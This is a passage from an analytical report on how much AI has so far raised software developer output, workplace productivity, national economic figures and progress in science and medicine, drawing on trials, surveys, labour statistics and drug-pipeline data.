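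The gains varied widely between developers and between codebases. Adopting AI brought an immediate jump of about 12%, and most of the remaining gain came as developers used it more. The heaviest users produced about three times as much as before, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing. High output may partly cause heavy use, so these figures don't show that a light user could triple output by using AI more. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12%, and not statistically significant, in older ones. METR's first trial took place in old, complicated code of this kind.

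The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests that fixed bugs increased faster than those that added features, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether those bugs were old or AI had introduced them.

Much of the extra work fell to code reviewers. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to check.

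| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Two measures showed no sharp drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to fix a bug soon after merging AI-written code than to add a feature. These measures detect mistakes that someone notices quickly, but not failures in the finished product or code that will be hard to change in two years. A decline in careful review could make both of those problems more likely.

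Open-source AI projects show a milder version of the same change. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people review about 80% of pull requests that show no sign of AI, and the share is typically about eight percentage points lower for those that do. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors cause it.

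Pull requests are only an intermediate product. Demirer and colleagues tracked the output of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, from individual lines of code to released software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

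| What they counted | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3x |

The same developers' gain could be reported as seventeenfold if measured in lines of code, or 30% if measured in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gain in releases to bottlenecks such as reviewing changes and deciding when software is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, so more code is a very poor replacement for that effort.

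A version of their model with a single stage shows how tight this limit is. Suppose that code and the human work after it start out equally important, and set both at 1:

output = (0.5 × code^−3 + 0.5 × human work^−3)^(−1/3)

The elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If the human work stays the same, 2.8 times as much code raises output by 24%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

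Another limit is how much people use the new software. Demirer and colleagues also looked at the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and at SourceForge, a site for downloading software. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, most sharply at Apple and Chrome, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, and a growing share had hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them; the data can't show which.

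The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be. A release with twice as many improvements also still counts as one release, so the 30% figure could understate the gain. Even so, the evidence fits He and colleagues' results well. Developers spend much of the time AI saves them on writing more code, which then waits for a reviewer or a user.

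### Whole projects done by AI alone

If human work limits the gains from AI, AI that finishes a whole project by itself could avoid that limit. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI can do this, using 240 real projects, most of them from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. The projects include animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

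An AI agent gets the client's written brief and files and must produce the finished work. Trained evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. They have no detailed checklist, because in early tests AI could meet every item and still produce unprofessional work. Evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI passes.

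In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the index's projects. By mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, helped by better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The index scores agents on 230 projects and keeps another ten as public examples, so the best result rose from about six projects to about 95 in thirteen months. With 230 projects, chance alone could move the latest score by about six percentage points either way.

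AI can become worth using long before it succeeds on most projects. Suppose a client tries the AI first, spends an hour checking the result, and hires a freelancer for 11.5 hours if it isn't good enough. At a 2.5% success rate, the average project takes 12.2 hours of human time, which is longer than hiring the freelancer from the start. At 41.3%, it takes 7.8 hours, about a third less than without AI. In this example, the AI starts to save time at a success rate of about 9%, which the best models passed only this year.

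The 41% score applies only to the projects tested, not to remote work as a whole. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to a client, work whose results take time to appear, and work that evaluators can't easily check in a web browser, including server programming. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The freelancers who did the projects also supplied the briefs, so the AI is always told what the client wants, and finding that out is often the hardest part of a real job. Since the rate counts a $100 logo the same as a $10,000 animation, AI's share of the money could be much lower than its share of the projects.

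In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on the index to correlate with real usefulness but argue that its tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can replace a profession. Fable 5.2 has the best score on the index, but it was one of the models that fell short of an employee's standard when Hong tried them on Epoch AI's own work.

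The index can also understate AI's usefulness because a design that is 90% finished counts as a failure, even if a freelancer could complete it in an hour. Trials of people working with AI would measure the time saved.

### How soon a trial goes out of date

Like surveys of researchers, trials can be out of date before their results come out. Cui and colleagues' trials of autocomplete appeared in a journal in 2026, by which time many programmers had moved on to agents that write whole features. The participant who described his part in METR's first trial warned that it would be a mistake to still cite the result three months later. On METR's trend, time horizons have grown about sixteenfold since that trial ended in June 2025.

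In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) described a design that avoids the refusal problem because every participant works with AI. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6, from February, or Fable 5, from June. Each spent eight hours of active work on the same task, making a model-training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

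That is a large gain from four months of progress, but it comes from a pilot with a single task, which suits AI well because every attempt can be scored by timing it. The pilot also doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. Multiplying 1.8x by the 1.2x from METR's second trial wouldn't give a valid estimate of this, because the tasks and the people were different.

A better model doesn't always bring a gain of this size in everyday work. He and colleagues tested whether developers who used AI pulled further ahead of those who didn't after each of three major model releases, including Opus 4.6. They found no clear effect, but so few developers were working without AI by then that the study could have missed a moderate one. Some trial results therefore go out of date faster than others. METR's finding that AI slowed developers by 19% depended heavily on what Claude could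 do in early 2025, whereas a shortage of reviewers will last until companies trust AI to approve its own code or find another way to check it.

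## What company surveys and national statistics show

Trials measure how AI affects their participants. Its effect on a country's output also depends on how many people use it, how much of the week they use it, and what happens to the time it saves. About a third of American employees now use AI at work at least a few times a week. By workers' own estimates, it saves about 2% of all working hours, which is hard to see in national statistics.

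### How many firms and workers use AI

The largest source on American firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks 200,000 businesses at a time whether they used AI in the past two weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The latest share using AI is 25.0%, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article on Goldman Sachs's AI tracker. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives 17.3% for November 2025, so the share has grown by more than 40% in about a year.

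Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable because the Bureau has changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and about 10% of firms said yes. When it began asking about any business function, the share jumped to about 18%, as Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment*. A chart that joins the two series makes this change in wording look like a surge in use. On 19 October 2026, an executive order changed the wording again, making the Bureau ask about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called AI.

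The survey also counts every business equally, whatever its size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of the Census data from around the start of 2026, found that 18% of firms used AI but those firms employed 32% of workers. By October, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. Many firms use it narrowly. In the study, 57% of adopters used it in three or fewer business functions.

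Firms used to adopt AI more slowly than they expected. TechInformed describes a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared firms' plans to use AI with their actual use six months later. In 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14%. By late 2025 their plans were about right, and Goldman now finds use 2.3 percentage points higher than firms predicted six months earlier.

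Gallup surveys employees instead of firms, using a panel it recruits by random sampling. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 16% of employees used AI daily in August 2026. The figure was 10% a year earlier, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*. Other surveys of workers give higher figures, mainly because they count lighter use. They include the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), which is run by three economists and summarised in the St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* Lazer, Uslu and colleagues' *AI and Time at Work* (2026) reports on a Northeastern University survey, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports on a household survey.

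| What counts as using AI at work | Survey | Date | Share of workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily use | Gallup | August 2026 | 16% |
| A few times a week or more | Gallup | August 2026 | 32% |
| Any use of generative AI last week | RPS | Second quarter of 2026 | 39% |
| At least once a month | Northeastern | Summer 2026 | 45% |
| At least a few times a year | Gallup | August 2026 | 53% |
| Any use for at least one of 11 tasks | Census Bureau | March 2026 | 55% |

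Half of American workers use AI, but that figure includes people who open a chatbot a few times a year.

Even regular users rely on AI for only part of their work. The RPS economists asked nearly 14,000 workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupations AI regularly helped with. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that fewer than 3% of tasks were done with AI by at least half of the people who do them. Use also differed from predictions based on estimates of AI's abilities. Only 16.8% of medical secretaries used it, against a prediction of 61%, while 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers did, about twice the predicted share. Many economic projections start from such predictions, so they can be wrong about adoption even if they are right about what AI can do.

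### What executives report

The consulting firm McKinsey asks people in companies whether AI has added to operating profit. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37% of respondents attributed at least some profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier. The share who called the impact significant and put it at 5% of profit or more also stayed at about 6%. Gains below 5% could still have grown, since a company that went from 1% to 4% would appear in the same group both times.

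The survey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 36% of them worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, so large companies are heavily overrepresented. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, far above the Census Bureau's figure for American businesses.

McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI. The flat 37% doesn't help it sell AI, but it does help it sell advice on getting more from AI. McKinsey recommends redesigning how work is done, which nearly three quarters of the most successful 6% of companies had done, compared with a quarter of the others. That fits the argument that reorganisation comes before large gains. However, well-run companies may be more likely both to reorganise and to profit, so the survey can't show whether reorganising caused the gains.

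*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), reports surveys of executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. The surveys ran from November 2025 to January 2026 and asked about AI's effects on each executive's own firm. The researchers worked with institutions that have less commercial interest in the results: the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank, the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta and Macquarie University.

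| Question | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Does the firm use AI? | 69% do |
| How much do the executives use it themselves? | 1.5 hours a week on average |
| Has it changed sales per employee in the past three years? | 89% report no effect |
| Has it changed employment in the past three years? | More than 90% report no effect |
| What will it do to productivity in the next three years? | +1.4% on average |
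| What will it do to employment in the next three years? | −0.7% on average |

The 89% figure rules out large gains at most firms but not small ones. A firm's sales per employee can easily move by several percent in a year because of prices, demand or one big contract, so an executive would have trouble noticing a 2% gain from AI. The figure is also compatible with the 4% gain at European firms cited earlier, which came from comparing firms' output, not from executives' memories.

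American executives expect AI to raise productivity by 2.25% over three years, or about 0.7 percentage points a year. That is ten times what Acemoglu expects AI to add to total factor productivity, although the two measures differ. Executives have a mixed record of forecasting AI's effects, though they may be well informed about their own plans. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In the 2026 survey, only 14% said it had, and 39% expected it to do so in the coming year.

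Individuals report more benefit from AI than their companies' accounts show. In McKinsey's survey, 80% said AI had improved their own productivity. Gallup found in May that 65% of employees at organisations with AI saw a positive effect on their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that AI had transformed how work gets done. People can be right about their own tasks even when their firm's profit doesn't change. For example, finishing a report on Tuesday instead of Wednesday adds no profit if the client meeting is on Friday.

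### Jobs, hours and pay

In Denmark, researchers can link workers' survey answers to government and payroll records, which don't depend on what people remember or choose to say. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard did this in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, such as accounting, teaching and software development. They then compared the earnings and recorded hours of users and non-users before and after chatbots arrived. They also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that didn't.

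Chatbot users in Humlum and Vestergaard's study reported saving about 3% of their time, but chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or recorded hours in any of the occupations studied. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects above 1%. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3% to 7% of the productivity gains reached workers as higher earnings. At that rate, a 3% time saving would raise pay by about 0.1% to 0.2%, which is far too little for the study to detect.

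The result is strong evidence about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, but the data end before coding agents became common. It is weaker evidence about output, because pay and hours don't measure what employees produced with any time they saved. Danish employees mostly work the hours in their contracts, so if they finish a task sooner and do something else with the time, their recorded hours stay the same.

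The most prominent US study based on employment records is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025), which used data from ADP, a large payroll company. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to that of young workers in less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the relative decline for young workers was about 19% in the study's August 2026 update.

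The 19% is a relative decline, so part of it can come from growth in jobs that AI can't do, such as nursing. If young employment fell by 10% in exposed occupations and grew by 11% in the others, the gap would be 19% (0.90 / 1.11 = 0.81), even though only 10% of young workers' jobs in the exposed occupations had disappeared.

Critics replied that hiring of young software developers began to fall in 2022, before AI could do much of their work. Interest rates were rising then, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen had anticipated part of this objection by comparing workers within the same firm at the same time. This removes the effects of anything that affects all of a firm's staff equally, but not the effects of a firm's decision to save money by hiring fewer beginners. A shock from 2022 is a less natural explanation for a gap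 that was still widening four years later, although firms can be slow to resume hiring.

Economists at Yale's Budget Lab measured how quickly the mix of occupations in the US workforce was changing and reported in October 2025 that they found no clear break since ChatGPT's release. There could still be a large change among people in their early twenties in the most exposed occupations, because they are a small part of the workforce and such a change would barely affect the overall mix.

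The Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over six months. In the survey that ended in February 2026, Tabarrok reports, 2.3% said employment had increased, 2.0% said it had decreased and 95.7% said it hadn't changed. These are shares of firms, not jobs, though the answers were similar for firms of every size. A firm that hires two graduates instead of four might also report no change.

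Goldman's counts are less useful than they look. Lichtenberg reports 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, about 5,000 a month. A separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas fell from a record 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October. Use of AI rose over those months, so the 97% drop suggests that the count depends heavily on a few large announcements and on what companies choose to blame. The Challenger count also misses jobs that firms never advertise. Goldman's own model, which tries to include them, put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in June. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in August the bank still described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers".

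### From hours saved to national output

The RPS asks people who used generative AI for their job in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. In the second quarter of 2026, workers used AI in 6.3% of all working hours. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, estimate that AI saved 2.17% of working hours, counting non-users as saving nothing.

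share of all hours saved = share of hours worked with AI × hours saved per hour with AI

Dividing 2.17% by 6.3% gives 0.34, so workers got about as much done in an hour with AI as in 1.34 hours without it. The survey's earlier waves gave almost the same result. Bloomberg Law's *US Workers See AI-Induced Productivity Growth, Fed Survey Shows* (2025) quoted a gain of 33% per hour of use. The total gain has grown because people use AI for more of the week. The reported gain per hour of use has hardly changed, despite nearly two years of better models.

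The saving from AI rose from 1.81% to 2.17% over the year. That increase of 0.36 percentage points was AI's contribution for the year, about a sixth of the 2.1% official growth in American productivity. The full 2.17% is not comparable with the official figure, because it includes everything AI has saved since it arrived, while the official figure covers a single year's growth.

Even that assumes that 1% more working time gives 1% more output. SmartBrief's *AI productivity is finally hitting the real economy* cites an early 2025 estimate, based on a standard model of production, that saving 1.6% of hours raised productivity by 1.3%. Output rises less than working time in such models because the amount of equipment stays the same. The next table applies this 1.3-to-1.6 ratio and some other assumptions to the latest figures.

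| Assumption | Total gain so far | Added in the past year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All the time saved becomes output | 2.2% | 0.36 points |
| The same, adjusted with the production model's ratio | 1.8% | 0.29 points |
| Half of the time saved becomes output | 1.1% | 0.18 points |
| The true gain is twice what workers report | 4.3% | 0.72 points |

There are three reasons to treat the first row as an upper bound. People judge their own savings badly, as in METR's 2025 trial, where developers felt faster but were slower. They also may not spend the saved time on work. Royle's *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks* describes research by Zoom in which workers got back about 30 minutes a day and used some of it for errands and exercise. Zoom sells workplace software and has an interest in showing that it saves time, but has no obvious reason to exaggerate how much of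 that time goes to errands and exercise. Finally, saving one person time can take up someone else's, for example when a colleague has to check a long report that AI wrote in a minute.

Other omissions could make the same row a lower bound. The question is about finishing the same amount of work, so it leaves out better work and work that nobody would otherwise have done. It also leaves out AI that runs without an employee, such as a system that answers customers by itself. The highest available answer is "more than 4 hours", which may hide most of the heaviest users' gains.

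In the Northeastern survey of 20,275 workers, 9% said AI saved them at least eight hours a week, and this group accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. Another 24% saved between one and eight hours. Even if everyone in each group saved only the minimum, the average over all workers would be 0.96 hours (9% × 8 + 24% × 1), or 2.4% of a 40-hour week, so the survey's actual average must be higher. But the respondents came from online panels, not a random sample, and those who reported saving a full working day every week may be counting tasks they would never have done without AI.

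People with high incomes also save the most time. When Lazer and colleagues valued each saved hour by household income, the top 10% of workers received 68% of the total value. If income reflects the value of an hour's work, counting hours understates the gain in output. The 68% figure also means that most workers have so far gained little or nothing.

### Productivity, investment and labour's share

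The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years, although the share of employees using AI daily at least doubled in that time. But the survey estimates imply that AI adds only a few tenths of a percentage point a year to productivity growth, so a slight slowdown elsewhere in the economy would be enough to hide its effect.

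Growth in gross domestic product (GDP) looks much more impressive. Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that the government raised its first estimate partly because of business investment in AI. The 4.3% is an annual rate, so the economy grew by about 1.1% in the quarter itself. One strong quarter is weak evidence of a trend, and GDP can also grow because people work more hours.

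GDP counts a data centre as output when a company builds it, whether or not anyone later benefits from the AI it runs. Lichtenberg reports that investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, a rise equal to 2.1% of GDP. Spread over nearly four years, that is a little over half a percentage point of GDP growth a year, before subtracting imports.

GDP counts only what a country produces, so spending on imported hardware doesn't add to it. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $60 million on servers from abroad, investment rises by $100 million but GDP rises by only $40 million. At that ratio, AI hardware would have added about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth, not half a point. That is similar to the contribution from time saved, so we can't tell from these figures whether the US has so far gained more output from building AI or from using it.

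Investment adds to growth only while it is rising, so spending that stays at a record level adds nothing further. Workers, however, keep saving time for as long as they use AI, even if nobody builds another data centre. Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend, but those jobs are a cost of producing AI, and most of them end when the buildings are finished.

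US workers' share of national income is falling. Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026). This puts 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Workers can still gain when their share falls. If income grows by 4% while their share drops from 50% to 49.6%, their total pay rises by about 3.2%.

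Labour's share of income could be falling because AI is replacing workers, or because chip makers and cloud companies are earning unusually high profits from the construction boom. AI is used for only 6.3% of working hours, so the second explanation seems at least as likely. To support the first, the share would have to fall most in the industries that use AI most, not only in those that sell it.

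### Why the effect is still small

The overall gain is small mostly because people don't use AI much. If they use it in 6.3% of their working hours and save a third of an hour for each hour of use, the total gain can't be much above 2%, however well the rest of the economy adapts. Equitable Growth reports that people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, which suggests that use is low partly because many others are still learning. Privacy rules and the consequences of mistakes also limit use in some occupations.

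Some of the saved time probably produces nothing, which would reduce the gain further. The Danish results are consistent with this, although they don't measure output. In Kemp (2026), *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, frequent users reported spending less time on searching and writing, while most saw no change in collaboration or mental effort. Employers may now be filling more of the saved time with extra work. Among workers in the Northeastern survey who said almost everyone at their workplace uses AI, 66% said their employer expects more work from them, compared with 25% of those who said only a few people use it.

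The evidence on the other explanations is thinner. Reorganising could be lowering firms' productivity at first, the dip in the productivity J-curve, but most firms haven't reorganised much yet. Statistics could be missing improvements in quality, such as clearer documents or faster answers for customers. Or the gains could be smaller than people think, in which case wider use would add little. Most of the data needed to tell these explanations apart don't exist yet.

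| Explanation | Data that would test it |
| --- | --- |
| Few hours of use | Productivity by industry beside hours of AI use, to see whether heavy users are already pulling ahead |
| Saved time goes unused | Records of finished work and working hours for the same people before and after they get AI |
| Costs of reorganisation | Firms' spending on training and redesign, followed by their output for several years |
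| Mismeasurement | Direct measures of quality, such as error rates and waiting times, alongside sales |
| Small true gains | Trials that give AI to whole teams at random and measure finished output |

The Census Bureau is best placed to supply the first and third, because it could link firms' answers about AI to their revenue and payroll over time. Outside researchers have no comparable records, and surveys like McKinsey's don't follow most of their respondents from year to year.

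If the main explanation is that workers use AI for few hours, national figures should change noticeably once they use it for around a quarter of working hours. At today's reported gain per hour, that would save 8.5% of hours. Reaching that share within three years would add about two percentage points a year to productivity growth, roughly doubling it. The share of hours rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in about 21 months. It will reach a quarter in about 15 years if it keeps adding the same number of points each year, or in less than six if it keeps growing by the same percentage.

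## How far AI has sped up science and medicine

Better health is one of the main benefits that AI companies promise, though it would barely show up in productivity figures. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the largest such promise with a schedule, that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. According to Asimov Press's *Levers for Biological Progress*, what he imagines includes treatments for nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and an end to most cancers.

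The 5 to 10 years begin only once "powerful AI" exists, which Anthropic expected by early 2027. The essay assumes that powerful AI will arrive reasonably soon and describes what could follow if everything goes right. If it arrived at the start of 2027, the period would end between 2032 and 2037. If it arrived in 2035, nobody could say until at least 2040 whether the prediction had failed.

### Why Amodei expects a tenfold speed-up

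Amodei thinks that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are new ways to measure or alter living things, such as CRISPR gene editing. He expects AI to make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because it would do a biologist's whole job, including choosing the experiments and directing lab robots or people to run them.

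The argument holds only if a shortage of talent is what limits discoveries. Amodei notes that the same few people often make several discoveries, often with little money. Many discoveries could also have come sooner. For example, biologists knew in the 1980s that bacteria have CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Most discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once.

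Hindsight makes it easier to see that a discovery could have come sooner, so these examples may exaggerate how many discoveries are waiting to be made. It is also uncertain how much a higher rate of discovery would speed up overall progress. If major discoveries drive half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace, ten times as many discoveries would make progress only 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1). Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress instead of 100. Amodei argues that the rest of biology mostly follows from major discoveries.

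He names several limits himself. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and studies of people can take decades. Biological data is noisy, living things are complicated, and clinical trials involve a lot of bureaucracy. He is therefore very sceptical that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, though he expects it to find ways around some of these limits over time.

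### How quickly people can check and use a result

AI has had more effect so far in fields where people can test its results quickly.

| Field | How people check a result | Time this takes | What has to happen next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Read the proof or run it through a proof checker | Minutes to months | Somebody finds a use for it |
| Weather forecasting | Compare the forecast with the weather | Days | Forecasters rely on it and the public acts on the warning |
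| Cancer screening | Run a trial and wait to see which cancers it missed | Years | Clinics adopt it |
| New drugs | Run three phases of trials | About nine years on average | Regulators approve it and doctors prescribe it |

Mathematics has moved fastest, which few forecasters expected. Besides the unit distance conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis, AI solved what Sophie Huiberts (2026) calls the two big open problems in optimisation in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. One solution is a new algorithm for linear programming, which finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. The number of arithmetic steps the algorithm needs doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. Companies already solve such problems with good software, so this theoretical advance won't necessarily speed up their planning.

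Another breakthrough has little practical benefit. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes a standard assumption about how hard it is to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero, using a proof first found by an internal Anthropic model. For a list of n numbers, the steps needed fall from roughly n² to n^1.9992. With a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the steps, even if each step takes no longer than before. The result matters to theorists because many had assumed that no such saving was possible.

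AI weather forecasts are already in everyday use. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts about as good, on average, as earlier models' two-day ones. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and ranks DeepMind's among its best tools. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, found that up to 6 September DeepMind's model had predicted this season's storm tracks better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and storm strength about as well.

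That is a realised gain in accuracy, and an extra day's warning gives people more time to leave. The lives and property it has saved are harder to measure. The 30% gap suggests that some of the improvement hasn't yet reached the official forecasts. Adoption was probably quick because forecasters could run the model alongside their old ones, compare them after every storm, and ignore it when they distrusted it.

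*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of breast-cancer screening in about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Women in the AI group had 12% fewer cancers diagnosed between screenings, but the difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, which ecancer also reported, AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

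The clearest benefit is the saving in work. The effect on health is less certain. As a rough calculation, if the two groups were the same size and doctors found 1,000 cancers in the group without AI, they found 738 at screening and 262 between screenings. The AI group had 12% fewer between screenings, or about 231. If those were 19.5% of its cancers, about 950 were found at screening. AI therefore found about 210 more cancers at screening, but only about 30 fewer appeared before the next one. Most of the other 180 or so would have been found later or never. Finding them early may spare some women harsher treatment, but others may be treated for a cancer that would never have harmed them. It would take many more years to show whether fewer women die.

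### Where the AI-designed drugs stand

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. These are three of the most advanced candidates.

| Drug | Condition | AI's part | Stage | Next date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis, a skin disease | Helped to assess more than 13,000 compounds for a known target | Under FDA review | Decision due in mid-March 2027 |
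| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine) | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs | Chose the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3, with about 320 patients | Main results expected in October 2029 |
| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody | Two phase 3 trials, each with 786 patients planned | Main results expected in late 2028 or early 2029 |

Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reports that Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients within 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% for an approved rival. Its late-stage trials included nearly 3,000 patients in total, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

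Nimbus, the company that discovered the psoriasis pill, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. If the FDA approves the pill, some headlines will probably call it the first AI drug, and Reuters' *Takeda's AI-crafted psoriasis pill succeeds in late-stage studies* (2025) already calls it "AI-crafted". But Nimbus's head of research has said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use". IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, dates the modelling to about 2016, and Nimbus identified the compound in 2020. Approval in March would therefore come about seven years after Nimbus identified the compound and eleven after the work began. We could learn little from it about today's AI, which didn't exist when Nimbus chose the molecule.

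Rentosertib is a better test. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how AI ranked possible targets using data from diseased lungs and earlier research. The AI ranked a protein called TNIK first, which nobody had studied as a target for this disease, and then generated molecules to block it. Chemists made and tested the most promising ones. Getting from the target to a candidate ready for safety tests took about 18 months. The industry usually takes three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, or 2.5 to four, according to Insilico Medicine (2026).

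In a 12-week phase 2a trial, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. A gain of about 80 millilitres is large enough for patients to benefit. However, AJMC reports only 18 patients on that dose and 17 on placebo, and the trial was mainly a test of safety. The phase 3 trial follows each patient for a year and should show whether the gain is real and persists.

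Other candidates have failed, including one from Verge Genomics for the nerve disease ALS. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that AI drugs tend to succeed more often than others in phase 1, but this advantage may not last in later phases. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a drug is safe enough to continue, so an AI-designed molecule that people tolerate well can pass even if it blocks a protein with little influence on their disease.

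### From a new molecule to an approved drug

*Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives the average length of each phase in 2011–2020. These add up to 10.5 years from the first human trial to approval. BIO, the American biotechnology industry's trade body, reports the same total. The first column of the table adds four years for finding a target and choosing a molecule. The last column combines the shortest times in the FDA's general guidance, taking "several months" as half a year, with zasocitinib's six-month review.

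| Stage | Average (years) | Discovery as fast as rentosertib's | Instant discovery | Instant discovery and the shortest trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
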